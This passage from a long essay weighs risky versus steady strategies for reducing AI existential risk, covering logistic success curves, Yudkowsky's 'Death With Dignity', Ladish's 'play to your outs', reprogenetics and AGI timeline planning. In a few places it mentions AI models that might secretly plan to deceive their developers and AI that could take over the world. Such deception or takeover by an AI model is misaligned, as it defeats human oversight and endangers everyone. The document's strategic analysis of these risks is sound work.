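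MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue, illustrates the bottom of the curve with a company building drones that trade goods. Its managers care so little about security that the odds against a safe product are a million to one. An expert's advice might improve them to 200,000 to one, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance. The expert would gladly help a project with a 15% chance but advises giving up on this one. A gamble of plus or minus 2 would only raise the company's chance from one in a million to about four in a million. People in a truly hopeless position therefore gain little by gambling, even though they also have little to lose.

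Even when the chance of success is only 1%, a steady project certain to add 1.3 to the log-odds would raise that chance by about as much as the gamble does. The gamble is better only if the steady work available would add less than 1.3.

When a person can't decide which experts to believe, gambling can lower their overall chance of success even if that chance is below 50%. Suppose they give equal weight to a pessimist who puts the chance at 1% and an optimist who puts it at 80%, for an average of about 40%. If the pessimist is right, the gamble raises the chance from 1% to 3.5%, and if the optimist is right, it lowers the chance from 80% to 66%. The average falls to about 35%. A known 40% chance would rise to about 46%, but the table's result for known chances doesn't carry over to an average of such different estimates.

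The gamble can lose a great deal if the optimist is right and gain very little if the pessimist is right. This person would have to be about 85% confident in the pessimist for the gamble to be worthwhile. The disagreement over AI is much like this example, since Yudkowsky puts the chance of survival near zero and Hubinger's estimate is compatible with a good chance. Anyone who finds both views credible has a weaker case for gambling than their overall probability suggests, while someone who has firmly accepted Yudkowsky's view has a stronger one.

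### When nobody knows the requirement

The dramatic figures in the first table depend on R being exactly 100, but nobody knows what R is for alignment. Suppose R averages 100 with a standard deviation of 40, and this uncertainty is independent of the plan's own, so the variances add. A steady plan with m = 60 and s = 10 then has a 17% chance of success, because the problem may be fairly easy. A bold plan with the same average and s = 40 has a 24% chance.

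The bold plan is still more likely to succeed, but by a factor of less than one and a half, down from about 5,000. Ten more units of steady progress would raise the chance of success to 23%, almost as much as quadrupling the spread does. The bold plan was previously worth choosing with any average above −60, but now its average must be at least about 45. People who cannot say how hard a problem is should therefore give more weight to how much a plan achieves on average.

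The same is true of one person's choice of job. Imagine someone who can either add one unit of progress for certain or start a project with a 1% chance of adding 50 units, which is half a unit on average. The rest of the field will produce 60 units on average, and success requires 100. If the standard deviation of the field's total is 10, the chance of success is 0.005% with the sure unit and 0.8% with the project, so the project is far better. If the standard deviation is 40, the chance is 15.9% without this person's contribution, 16.5% with the sure unit and 16.3% with the project. The sure unit is then slightly better, even though the field is just as far behind.

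When the field's result is very uncertain, the field already has a fair chance of ending up just short of the goal, where one more unit of progress would be enough to reach it. One person then has little reason to add more uncertainty and should mainly look for the job with the highest average contribution. This is a serious problem for step 4 of the argument for the riskier path, which claims that ordinary work makes almost no difference. Someone can make that claim only if they are confident that the field will fall well short.

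The formula also assigns no value to partial success. Although humanity either survives or does not, safety work can have other benefits, such as preventing smaller disasters or leaving a better starting point for the next attempt. Suppose every unit of progress has some value of its own, and compare the steady plan (m = 60, s = 10) with the bold plan that has a lower average (m = 50, s = 40), when success takes exactly 100 units. The bold plan gives up ten units on average for about an 11% chance of reaching the goal. It is worth choosing only if reaching the goal is worth at least 95 ordinary units. Someone who thinks the goal is humanity's survival will readily agree that it is, but someone working on a less extreme risk may not.

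The threshold does not have to be sharp. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, use a smooth S-shaped curve for the value of money to someone struggling to meet basic needs. With this curve, taking risks is still the better choice below the threshold, and caution is better just above it.

For a riskier plan to be better, the deadline also has to be final. One reader of *down by 30* objected that no game is played only once, and another would have rested the best players to keep them from injury. The post's author agreed that this is usually sensible but considered AI an exception, because there would be no next season after a catastrophe. That is true of a catastrophe, but most projects succeed or fail years earlier and leave their staff with more work to do. A failure that uses up a team's money and reputation reduces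 what its members can contribute before the final deadline, so even a field with one such deadline can have good reasons to avoid these failures.

### Best attempts and weakest parts

The discussion so far has treated progress as the sum of everyone's efforts. Economists distinguish two other ways efforts can combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) describes a "best-shot" rule, under which the result depends only on the largest individual effort, and a "weakest-link" rule, under which it depends only on the smallest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains the difference with the defence of a city. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, one excellent builder can save everyone. If it has a single wall of uneven height, the enemy will climb over at the lowest point.

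Whether more spread helps depends largely on whether one success is enough or every part must hold. Suppose ten teams work independently, each averaging 60 against a requirement of 100. If one success is enough, raising each team's standard deviation from 10 to 40 lifts the chance that at least one succeeds from 0.03% to 82%. Suppose instead that the teams average 120 and each looks after one part of a system. If every part must hold, the same increase in spread cuts the chance of success from 79% to 2.5%.

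The 82% also assumes that the teams fail for different reasons and that someone can recognise the attempt that worked. Ten copies of one mistaken idea are no better than one copy. If people can't tell which method worked and adopt one of the ten at random, the chance falls back to 16%. A company testing vaccines can measure which one protects people, but alignment researchers may find it much harder to tell a method that works from one that only appears to, particularly for systems more capable than any they have tested. Better tests would make everyone else's risky projects more valuable, so an unglamorous career in evaluation could be a good response to the same urgency.

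Existential safety contains both kinds of problem. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) classes fundamental advances, such as ways to prove that a system meets its specification, as best-shot problems, because others could adopt a solution once anyone found it. It classes basic safety and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development in one country could endanger people everywhere. Shared standards for assessing safety require the combined efforts of many organisations, which is closer to the single total in the threshold formula.

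AI developers also have to use what researchers discover. *alignment is not all you need* warns that developers racing to be first might not properly implement a solution to alignment even if they had one, and that careful companies could lose ground to careless ones. Suppose researchers have a 16% chance of finding a method, and there is a 30% chance that every developer who needs it will use it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 5%. Bold research that doubled the first chance would raise the total to about 10%, and so would dependable work on regulation that doubled the second. Universal adoption would matter less if one developer could use a safe and powerful system to protect everyone from the others' dangerous ones, but that developer would have to build its system first.

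The number of developers also matters. Varian shows that when people's costs differ and each acts in their own interest, adding people makes a system more reliable if their efforts add up and less reliable if it depends on the weakest effort. More research teams therefore improve the chance of a discovery, but more companies capable of building dangerous AI make it more likely that one is careless.

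Gambling can still be right in some weakest-link problems. If nine parts of a system are sound and the tenth is far below the requirement, people working on the tenth should consider a gamble, while those working on the other nine should avoid one. Protection against pandemics also calls for both gambles and caution. Several laboratories can try unusual vaccine designs, because the world needs only one to succeed. But a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses has to be reliable every day, however urgently its staff want faster progress.

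People may also neglect the two kinds of work to different degrees. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall further short of what a community needs when only the best effort counts than when only the weakest does. In the first case, each person can hope that someone else will succeed, whereas a person responsible for a weak link knows that everyone depends on it. This gives some support to 80,000 Hours' view that too few people pursue long shots, at least in research where one success would be enough. An ambitious theorist might reasonably pursue one, and *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends a version of this approach to people who expect to lose. It doesn't suit an engineer responsible for keeping an AI company's models secure, because relying on an unusual idea with a 16% chance of working would probably leave the models unprotected.

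## Do poor odds justify working on a long shot?

The mathematics of gambling when behind treats each plan's chances as known. People who work on existential risk have to guess those chances, and someone desperate for a way out has a motive to overestimate them. Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed this problem in "Death With Dignity", a LessWrong post of 1 April 2022. He told readers not to take a wild gamble, even though he considered humanity almost certain to lose to AI. The post's last lines let readers take it as an April Fools' joke, but Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote a reply, had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all the same things on other days.

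### Counting progress in log-odds

Yudkowsky was partly concerned with motivation, because few people can work hard to double a chance of survival that will still round to 0%. He proposed measuring success in log-odds instead, and called the units dignity. With base-2 logarithms, a project that doubles the odds of survival earns one point, whatever the starting odds. Ten such projects would raise a 0.1% chance to about 51%. He expected bad news to cancel most of these gains, but the measure gives people a goal they can reach.

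Modest work also earns points. Yudkowsky expected that research into the inner workings of AI models would at best give a company a speculative warning that its model might be planning to deceive people, and that the managers would carry on regardless. The warning would still be worth giving, because it would leave humanity slightly better placed if he turned out to be wrong about something else.

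Log-odds and probability can rank projects differently. Someone who cared only about dignity would have no reason to take the earlier gamble, which raised a 1% chance of survival to 3.5% on average but left the average log-odds unchanged. One commenter on the post defended log-odds as a short-term guide for people near the bottom of the success curve, who should still aim for the highest probability in the long run. Even as a short-term guide, log-odds make gambling less attractive than probability does.

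### "We're all dead anyway"

An imaginary questioner in the post has a clever scheme for saving the world. The scheme is probably misguided, but if it can't work everyone will die, so the questioner proposes to act as though it will. The reasoning has a precise form. Let A be an assumption that the scheme needs. For any plan,

value of the plan = P(A) × value if A is true + P(not A) × value if A is false

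If humanity is doomed whenever A is false, the last term is zero for every plan. The best plan is then the one that does the most good if A is true, even if A is very unlikely.

The algebra is correct, so a critic has to deny that everything is already lost if A is false. Yudkowsky denies this directly in two of his four reasons for rejecting the scheme.

Yudkowsky first argued that worlds in which humanity survives do not look like the questioner's. If rescue came, he thought, it would probably come from a development that nobody was counting on, and the people able to use it would be those who had kept working on the situation as it really was. The history of flight gives this some support. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Yet the brothers flew in 1903, after testing many wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel rather than assuming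 that their existing wings would work. One success cannot show how often such surprises happen, and Yudkowsky expected more bad surprises than good ones.

He also thought desperate schemes usually do harm. People who answer every objection with "otherwise we're doomed" will dismiss warnings about side effects in the same way, and their schemes take money and staff from work that might have helped. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he applied this to violence. He wrote that killing puppies won't cure a child's cancer, however certain the parent is that the child has it. If one AI company or researcher stopped, others would buy the same chips and continue, so he expects only an international ban enforced by states to work. Violence would also lose the movement the public sympathy it needs to win such a ban.

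The other two reasons concern the chances themselves.

### How assumptions multiply

People seldom stop at one convenient assumption. When they meet another unwelcome fact, they decide they may as well assume it away too, and they do not keep count. Yudkowsky's rule was that even if there were a sound argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

Suppose a researcher has a new alignment method and makes three assumptions, each with a chance that takes the earlier ones as given.

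| Assumption | Chance | Share of possible worlds still in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is at least ten years away | 40% | 40% |
| Every leading AI company will adopt the method | 30% | 12% |
| It will work on systems more capable than any tested | 10% | 1.2% |

All three hold in only 1.2% of possible worlds, so a project with a 50% chance of success in those worlds has a 0.6% chance overall. An ordinary project that raised humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point would be better. But a researcher who has stopped thinking about the other 98.8% of worlds compares 50% with 1%, and the long shot seems obviously better.

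An assumption distorts the comparison between plans when one plan needs it and the others do not. If every available plan would fail unless alignment is possible, then assuming that it is possible favours none of them.

Yudkowsky's remaining, harsher reason is that in a complicated, untested field, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has none. Even one that looked certain to him, he wrote, might have about a 50% chance. He offered no data for these figures, and a simple discount doesn't explain them, since halving every estimate would turn 40% into 20% rather than zero. They make more sense if the problems a planner can see are a sign of many others that the planner can't. A plan that looks 40% likely to work but must also get past six hidden obstacles, with a 50% chance at each, would succeed about 0.6% of the time.

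Nobody knows how many hidden obstacles there are. The discount for them also applies to conventional plans, and someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would think few of those 40% likely to work. It is therefore a reason to distrust any single plan for victory, but only a weak reason to prefer ordinary projects to strange ones. Ordinary projects fare better mainly because they can be useful without saving the world by themselves.

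None of this rules out long shots. When a commenter suggested reviving strategies discarded as too risky, Yudkowsky replied that he was much more cheerful about long shots that "don't explode" when they fail. By his standard, a person may work on something that will almost certainly fail, as long as they estimate the odds honestly and failure wouldn't hurt other people's chances.

### Playing to your outs

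Ladish agreed with most of this but disliked the slogan, which made him think of terminally ill patients accepting death. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he took a different slogan from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is an unlikely development that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind can try to limit the damage, which usually only delays defeat, or can work out which cards would win the game and play to be ready if one turns up.

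Ladish said his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and that they differed in mindset. He cared about motivation for a practical reason. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that it was harder to work because Yudkowsky kept saying every plan would fail. Ladish was fairly confident that his framing helped people like him, but much less sure that it suited everyone.

Since people in real life aren't told what their outs are, he expected them to spend most of their time looking for them. They might search for alignment methods, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would give everyone more time. He also thought it legitimate to work on one thing that has to go right for humanity to survive, even though the other necessary things probably won't. Doing so assumes that those other things will go right, but that assumption doesn't favour one plan over another. He did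 not think the slogan allowed people to bet on a particular clever scheme, to adopt the nearest thing to an out when they had found none, or to do anything crazy or violent. He said most such plans are stupid and unlikely to work.

Several commenters doubted that readers would respect those limits. A card player with 40 cards left in the deck, two of which are outs that would win the game, knows that the next draw has a 5% chance of winning. One commenter objected that people facing AI can't list their outs this way, and may ruin outs they never noticed while playing to the ones they did. If someone knows of one out with a 1% chance, and outs they haven't thought of add up to 4%, a drastic act that doubles the first chance but halves the rest lowers the total from 5% to 4%. The person taking it would think their chance had doubled. Ladish answered that he knew of no outs himself, but was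 working on things that an out might require and hoping that somebody would find one.

Another commenter noted that one possible out is for the next few turns to go less badly than the player fears. A player hoping for that should just make generally good moves.

The slogan may also fail when many people follow it separately. A third commenter imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to do "a bunch of random stuff" at cross-purposes. One might try to make AI companies safer by persuading careful researchers to join, and another might try to slow the same companies by shaming anyone who worked there. Either plan could help on its own, but together they weaken each other. The objection is weaker for research, where ten independent attempts can be much better than one, as long as they do not compete for the same few experts.

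Harmful plans are also easier to invent than good ones, so a slogan that inspires mostly good projects could still do harm overall. If one destructive project cancels the benefit of twenty good ones, then to do any net good the slogan must inspire more than twenty good projects for each destructive one. Ladish granted the concern but thought that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example is only partly reassuring, because the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, though far less deadly than it might have been, killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

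A long shot can also do too much harm to be worth taking. In a game, any win is better than any loss, so a player should take whichever option is most likely to win. A commenter noted that a drastic step might be worth a great deal of suffering if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but much less if it improved them by 0.02%. People who ask only which option is most likely to succeed don't consider whether the improvement justifies the harm.

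### The hope that the pessimist is wrong

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, wrote in December 2022 that people who expect to fail by default will want to seek risk and play to their outs, because only luck can save them. As part of a wider defence of cautious betting, he listed this among the ideas that he thought had pushed his own community too far towards gambling.

His answer starts from the same pessimism. If the pessimists are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so their best remaining hope is that they are wrong. In that case, it would be especially bad for them to take large risks on everyone's behalf, because they would be acting on a mistaken view. The unilateralist's curse adds to the danger, because when many people can each act alone, the most mistaken of them may act for all.

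The earlier example of the pessimist and the optimist showed this for someone who couldn't choose between them, but it can also hold for someone who is nearly sure which one is right. Suppose a person is 95% confident in a view that gives humanity a 0.1% chance of survival, and 5% confident in a view that gives it a 60% chance. Their overall estimate is about 3.1%, and 97% of that comes from the view they think is probably wrong. A rash project that tripled the chance of survival under the first view would add 0.19 percentage points to the overall estimate. If it also lowered the chance under the second view from 60% to 50%, that would subtract 0.5 points.

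So a person can be 95% sure of doom and still have more to lose than to gain from a gamble. The exceptions are people who are nearly certain of doom and people who think humanity's odds would be poor even if they were wrong. The argument also depends on the project being able to do damage. A theorist who spends five years on an eccentric proof will hardly lower humanity's odds from 60%, so Garrabrant's reply is a strong objection to reckless political acts but a very weak one to harmless research that is unlikely to succeed.

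A pessimist who may be wrong about how much time is left has a reason to support some long shots, such as slow projects that pay off only if there turns out to be plenty of time.

### Smarter people as an out

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has chosen a project of this kind. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he is a mathematician who worked at MIRI for seven years and concluded that he was not smart enough to work out how to keep AI from destroying humanity. He doesn't think anyone else is either. Doom Debates' podcast episode *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025) describes how he then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which focuses on reprogenetics, the selection or editing of the genes that parents pass to their children. He hopes some of those children will be intelligent enough to solve alignment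 or find another way to avert the danger.

Companies already screen embryos for the combined effect of many genes. Benson-Tilsen's plan needs much stronger methods, such as growing eggs and sperm from stem cells and selecting among chromosomes. He wants interested parents to be able to have a child with an expected IQ of about 175, a level that roughly one person in a million reaches. He guesses that this is feasible and safe with a great deal of work, but he is still investigating how far the genetics allow it.

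The obvious difficulty is time, which he addressed in *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* in August 2026. He defines AGI more demandingly than most, as a system that can improve itself and would likely take over the world shortly after someone builds it. He concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if such a system arrives within 15 years. But he thinks alignment lacks ideas rather than money, so we can't realistically expect people now alive to solve it quickly. Many of his colleagues want an international pause in AI development, but he argues that a pause gains little unless somebody uses the time to make progress on a lasting solution. He regrets having spent years on alignment when he could have started on reprogenetics a decade earlier.

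He also argues that human intelligence amplification (making people smarter) is neglected, asking whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up amplification. Making adults smarter would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and he says he would probably join a project to do it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he expects it to take decades too. Scientists can study people already alive to learn which genes matter, but nobody knows how to make an adult brain much more capable, and each experiment would take months or years.

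His central calculation assumes a constant yearly chance h that AGI arrives and that its arrival is fatal. The chance of getting through n years is then (1 − h)ⁿ. If work done now means that rescue comes in year 40 and not in year 50, the benefit is

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

Benson-Tilsen gives the results for 5% and 10%. The same formula supplies the other two rows of the table.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Half of the risk falls within | Chance of getting through 40 years | Risk removed by rescue ten years sooner |
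|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 45% | 8.2 percentage points |
| 5% | 14 years | 13% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

The third row is surprising because bringing a 40-year project forward by a decade would still cut the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, even though someone who expects AGI within about seven years might dismiss such a project immediately.

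The figure describes what an entire field would achieve by saving ten years, and it assumes that the rescue works. If the yearly risk is 5%, one person who brought the rescue forward by a month, from the end of year 50, would reduce the total risk by about 0.03 percentage points. If the enhanced people had only a one in ten chance of succeeding, the reduction would be 0.003 points. Comparing this with a job in AI safety requires an equally careful estimate for that job, which hardly anyone has.

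Uncertainty about the yearly chance strengthens his case. Suppose a person thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. The average is 11%, and if the chance were known to be 11%, the ten years would be worth 0.65 points. Averaging the benefits in the table's first and last rows gives 4.1 points, over six times as much, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that AGI is a long way off. The gamble is worthwhile if the people who expect AGI soon are mistaken, and Garrabrant told pessimists to look for hope in that possibility.

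People disagree about how much weight long timelines deserve. Benson-Tilsen thinks it unreasonable to be more than 80% sure of AGI within 15 years. He argues that present models get most of their ability from copying what people have already written, and that researchers may still lack most of the ideas that AGI requires. A commenter replied with a list of advances from the previous three years and pointed to models that discover new theorems and security flaws. Benson-Tilsen, who doubts AI's ability to form good new concepts and to learn from few examples, answered that he had never doubted it could prove theorems or hack computers. If AI is already shortening the research that leads to AGI, as METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggests, the lower rows of the table become more plausible and the case for a 40-year project weakens quickly. A reader who curated the FAQ for LessWrong expected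 AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen did but still thought that more people should work on the problem.

When asked about human enhancement in the comments on his 2022 post, Yudkowsky doubted that there would be time for it but favoured starting anyway, as "a bit more dignified". In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), published under the name tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen reports that Yudkowsky regards intelligence amplification as a main way out, if not the only one, provided that somebody first delays AGI. This long shot depends on several unlikely conditions, but its supporters, unlike the questioner with the clever scheme, state those conditions and multiply by their probabilities.

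### Objections to the reprogenetics bet

Failure could injure children. One commenter argued that scientists know only the small effects of individual genes, and that it would be a grave mistake to assume these effects simply add up in a child who has very many of those genes. Measuring the side effects could take decades. Benson-Tilsen expects safety to limit how far anyone can push a trait. He points to evidence that the effects do add up across the ordinary range of intelligence, but a child with an expected IQ of 175 would be well outside that range.

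Unlike adults, future children can't consent to having their intelligence raised. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents already make many choices for children who cannot yet agree to them, and he wants clinics to ask the children for their views once they have grown up. But he accepts that having children so that they can save the world, which is his own motive, treats them partly as tools. He thinks society should judge reprogenetics mostly by whether it is good for the children, without considering AI.

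Other commenters recalled the history of eugenics, whose supporters also meant well and promised too much. He replies that eugenicists wanted the state or an elite to judge which traits were good, while he wants parents to choose for their own children. He admits that social pressure could narrow that choice, and that an authoritarian government might try to breed obedience, but he considers these dangers too small or too unlikely to outweigh the prevention of disease. His distinction answers the charge that his aims are eugenic, but he cannot guarantee what later governments would do with the technology.

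Public opposition makes success less likely. A 2020 Pew Research Center survey, which Benson-Tilsen cites, found that people in most of the countries covered thought it was a misuse of technology to change a baby's genes to raise intelligence, though they strongly supported doing so to reduce the risk of serious disease. Many countries also ban heritable gene editing. Benson-Tilsen prefers methods of selection, which those bans may not cover, and thinks opinion could change as it did towards in vitro fertilisation. One commenter asked whether a bright young person who wanted to reduce the risk from AI would waste their effort in such an unpopular field. Benson-Tilsen sees the unpopularity as the reason so much useful work remains undone.

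The most serious objection for someone worried about extinction is that smarter people might build AGI sooner. In his short answer, Benson-Tilsen applies a "reversal test" by asking whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk. He says it would not, and that a higher level of intelligence is probably safer because the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one. The first step is questionable because, if clever people are the ones building dangerous AI, a less clever population might well take longer to build it.

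Benson-Tilsen's other arguments are better. People may not get a second attempt after building a dangerous system, so they have to understand AI in advance to make it safe. Those who only want to make AI more powerful can learn from repeated failure. He therefore expects extra intelligence to help safety work more than efforts to increase AI's power. He also expects more intelligent researchers to recognise the danger sooner, though he admits that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs. A commenter thought past experience suggested the opposite, because drawing brilliant people into thinking about AGI had already been tried and had mainly sped up AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen listed the reasons he could think of that his project might raise the risk, and asked readers for any he had missed.

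Enhanced people would not have to speed up AGI much to cancel the benefit of reprogenetics. Suppose that the yearly chance of AGI is 5% and that, without reprogenetics, some other rescue would come in year 50. Enhanced people begin work in year 25 and succeed in year 40, but their presence raises the yearly chance of AGI during those 15 years. If it rises to 6%, the added chance of a rescue before AGI falls from 5.2 percentage points to 3.3. If it rises to a little over 8%, the benefit disappears.

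How much safety work is lost to the project depends on who joins it. Another commenter observed that the geneticists and stem cell biologists it needs would rarely have become AI safety researchers, so the safety field loses little when they join. It loses more when an alignment researcher retrains, unless that researcher, like Benson-Tilsen, has already concluded that their alignment work was leading nowhere.

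## How should an uncertain deadline shape a career?

Reprogenetics could help only if AGI arrives late. Someone sure of a late date might join a reprogenetics project, while someone sure of an early one would look for work that produces results within months. Hardly anyone has good reason to be sure of either, so most people need a plan that allows for several possible dates.

Forecasters often summarize their timelines as a single year, usually the median, the date by which they think AGI is 50% likely. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that a single year is a poor guide for planning. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI soon, whose median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks was 2030, but whose 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord reads this as a 28% chance of such AI arriving during the current American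 presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is three to a hundred years away.

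Most people who write about this use the same rule for choosing under such uncertainty:

value of a plan = the sum, over all dates, of P(date) × the good the plan would do if AGI came then

The second factor is how much good the plan could do if the deadline falls on that date, and it can outweigh the first. A date that is 20% likely deserves more of a person's attention than one that is 80% likely if they could do more than four times as much good in the 20% case.

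### Sprint or invest

A first-year university student worked through an example of the rule on the Effective Altruism Forum. The student could sprint, by learning machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to alignment at once, or invest, by staying at university and perhaps helping to build the field. If AGI comes soon, the sprint achieves 5 units of good and the investment achieves nothing, because everything changes before it pays off. If AGI takes somewhat longer, the sprinter achieves only 2 units, having used up their savings without laying deep foundations, and the investor achieves 50. With the two dates equally likely,

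sprint: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5

invest: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

Investing is 48 units better if AGI takes longer, and sprinting is 5 units better if it comes soon. Sprinting is therefore the better choice only if the probability of early AGI is above about 91% (odds of 48 to 5). The student thought that anyone that confident about something so uncertain should worry about their own judgement.

The student also said that the numbers were made up and that readers should substitute their own. Doing so greatly changes the answer.

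| Situation | Sprint (AGI soon / later) | Invest (AGI soon / later) | Sprinting wins if the chance of an early AGI is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's numbers | 5 / 2 | 0 / 50 | 91% |
| The sprinter goes on learning at work | 5 / 25 | 0 / 50 | 83% |
| Investing pays off much less | 5 / 2 | 0 / 10 | 62% |
| The sprinter is already skilled, and goes on learning | 20 / 25 | 0 / 50 | 56% |
| The same skilled person has little left to gain from study | 20 / 25 | 0 / 30 | 20% |

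Someone who thinks the two dates equally likely should invest in the first four cases and sprint in the last. The student's least convincing number is the 2, because a person who leaves university for two years and finds that AGI has not arrived can often go back, and will have learned something. But correcting that number alone barely changes the answer. The 50 matters more, because the argument for staying depends on preparation making a person about ten times as useful, and much preparation does not.

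The rule can also be unnatural to follow. Another Forum user imagined someone who thinks early AGI is seven times as likely as late AGI but who would be eight times as useful if it came late. Under the rule, that person should prepare for late AGI while believing that this work will almost certainly never matter. The user thought the strain could make the work worse, which would cancel the small advantage of preparing for late AGI.

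### What the world is like when AGI arrives

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Mia Taylor consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They compare only the leverage under each date, leaving aside how likely each one is.

People who favour planning for early dates usually point out that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and that the risk of an AI takeover will be higher. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points but add a factor that they think others have neglected. The value of preventing a takeover is

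the reduction in the chance of a takeover × the value of the future if there is no takeover

The second term depends on the date. If AI research is automated in 2027, progress will probably be sudden, and a single company or government might gain overwhelming power. If it happens later, institutions will have more warning, and philosophers and scientists will have more time to work out what to do. China will also have more time to take the lead, and both authors think a Chinese lead would make it more likely that a handful of people control the future. Each year before superintelligence also brings some risk of a great-power war or an engineered pandemic.

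Each author guessed the probability of avoiding each of four kinds of failure, such as fewer than 20 people gaining control of nearly all the world's resources, and multiplied the four probabilities together.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Relative value of the future, Taylor | Relative value of the future, MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

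MacAskill's figures are much lower mainly because he doubts that the people in power would have good enough values. Both still rate 2035 highest, with Taylor putting it 29% above 2027 and MacAskill 54% above. (Taylor's four guesses for 2045 in fact multiply to about 0.16, but the order stays the same.) So someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if the date were 2035 would have more leverage if it were 2027 only if they could then cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

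MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet that condition. They think funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively until there are people to hire. Money and staff also accumulate. The effective altruism movement has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and at those rates it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Some people, such as those trying to prevent coups, want to make the future better on the assumption that there is no takeover. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that these people plan for a deadline more than ten years away, because they expect humanity to be more likely to avoid a takeover if the deadline is that late.

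The authors admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. Their numbers support little more than the title's claim. A factor of 1.3 to 1.5 is also small compared with the differences between people. If the date is 2027, a skilled researcher might do many times more good than a beginner. By December 2026 that date was only a year away, so a newcomer who needed six months to find a useful job would have had about six months left to do it.

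### The case for acting as if time is short

Ord thinks that governments prepare too little for an early AGI, but that people already working on AI risk may prepare too little for a late one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, but still thought most people should concentrate on early ones. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thought that work aimed at early dates has more leverage, because the world will still resemble the present one, which makes it easier to see what would help. He expected work aimed at an early AGI to help with a late one more often than the reverse.

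Another argument favors preparing for the early date first. Suppose 500 people think AGI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in twenty. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, all 500 can spend the second decade preparing for the later date. Equal effort on each date would therefore require all of them to spend the first decade on the early one. The argument applies only to tasks that can wait. Building a movement that grows a little every year, negotiating a treaty that takes 15 years and teaching a generation of students can't be put off for a decade and then hurried.

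Which dates a person should plan for also depends on how likely they think catastrophe is. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people who think it fairly unlikely may see most of the danger in AGI arriving unusually early. For example, if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and would then have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with only 2% if it arrives late, about 71% of the danger comes from early arrival. People who think catastrophe almost certain may instead have reason to plan for late dates, since those may be the only ones that humanity has much chance of surviving.

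Ord takes some of his examples of patient work from his own life. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. When he began *The Precipice*, he worried that AGI might come too soon for a book to matter, but he now considers the book one of the best things he has done. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. Since he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%, a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Someone who put that chance at 50% would expect the book to keep half its value, and it would still be the better choice if it were otherwise more than twice as good as the alternative.

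In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says people avoid slow projects partly because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AGI arrives first. He distinguishes that regret from having made a bad decision, since someone can lose a bet that was worth making. However, his examples all succeeded, and people whose movements never grew or whose books nobody read have less reason to mention them. The 80% is the share of a project's value that remains after allowing for the deadline, and the original value may have been small.

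Another reader accepted broad timelines but denied that people working on AI risk were already well prepared for an early AGI. Many of them study problems other than alignment, and the reader had seen almost no research on how to solve those problems in a few years. The reader's best answer was to pause AI development. A delay would also give everyone else's slow projects more time.

### A master's degree that costs the most important years

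*Timelines to what?*, a post on the blog of Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, applies the rule to a specific choice. Someone could start an entry-level policy job immediately or take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective at work from then until the end of 2036.

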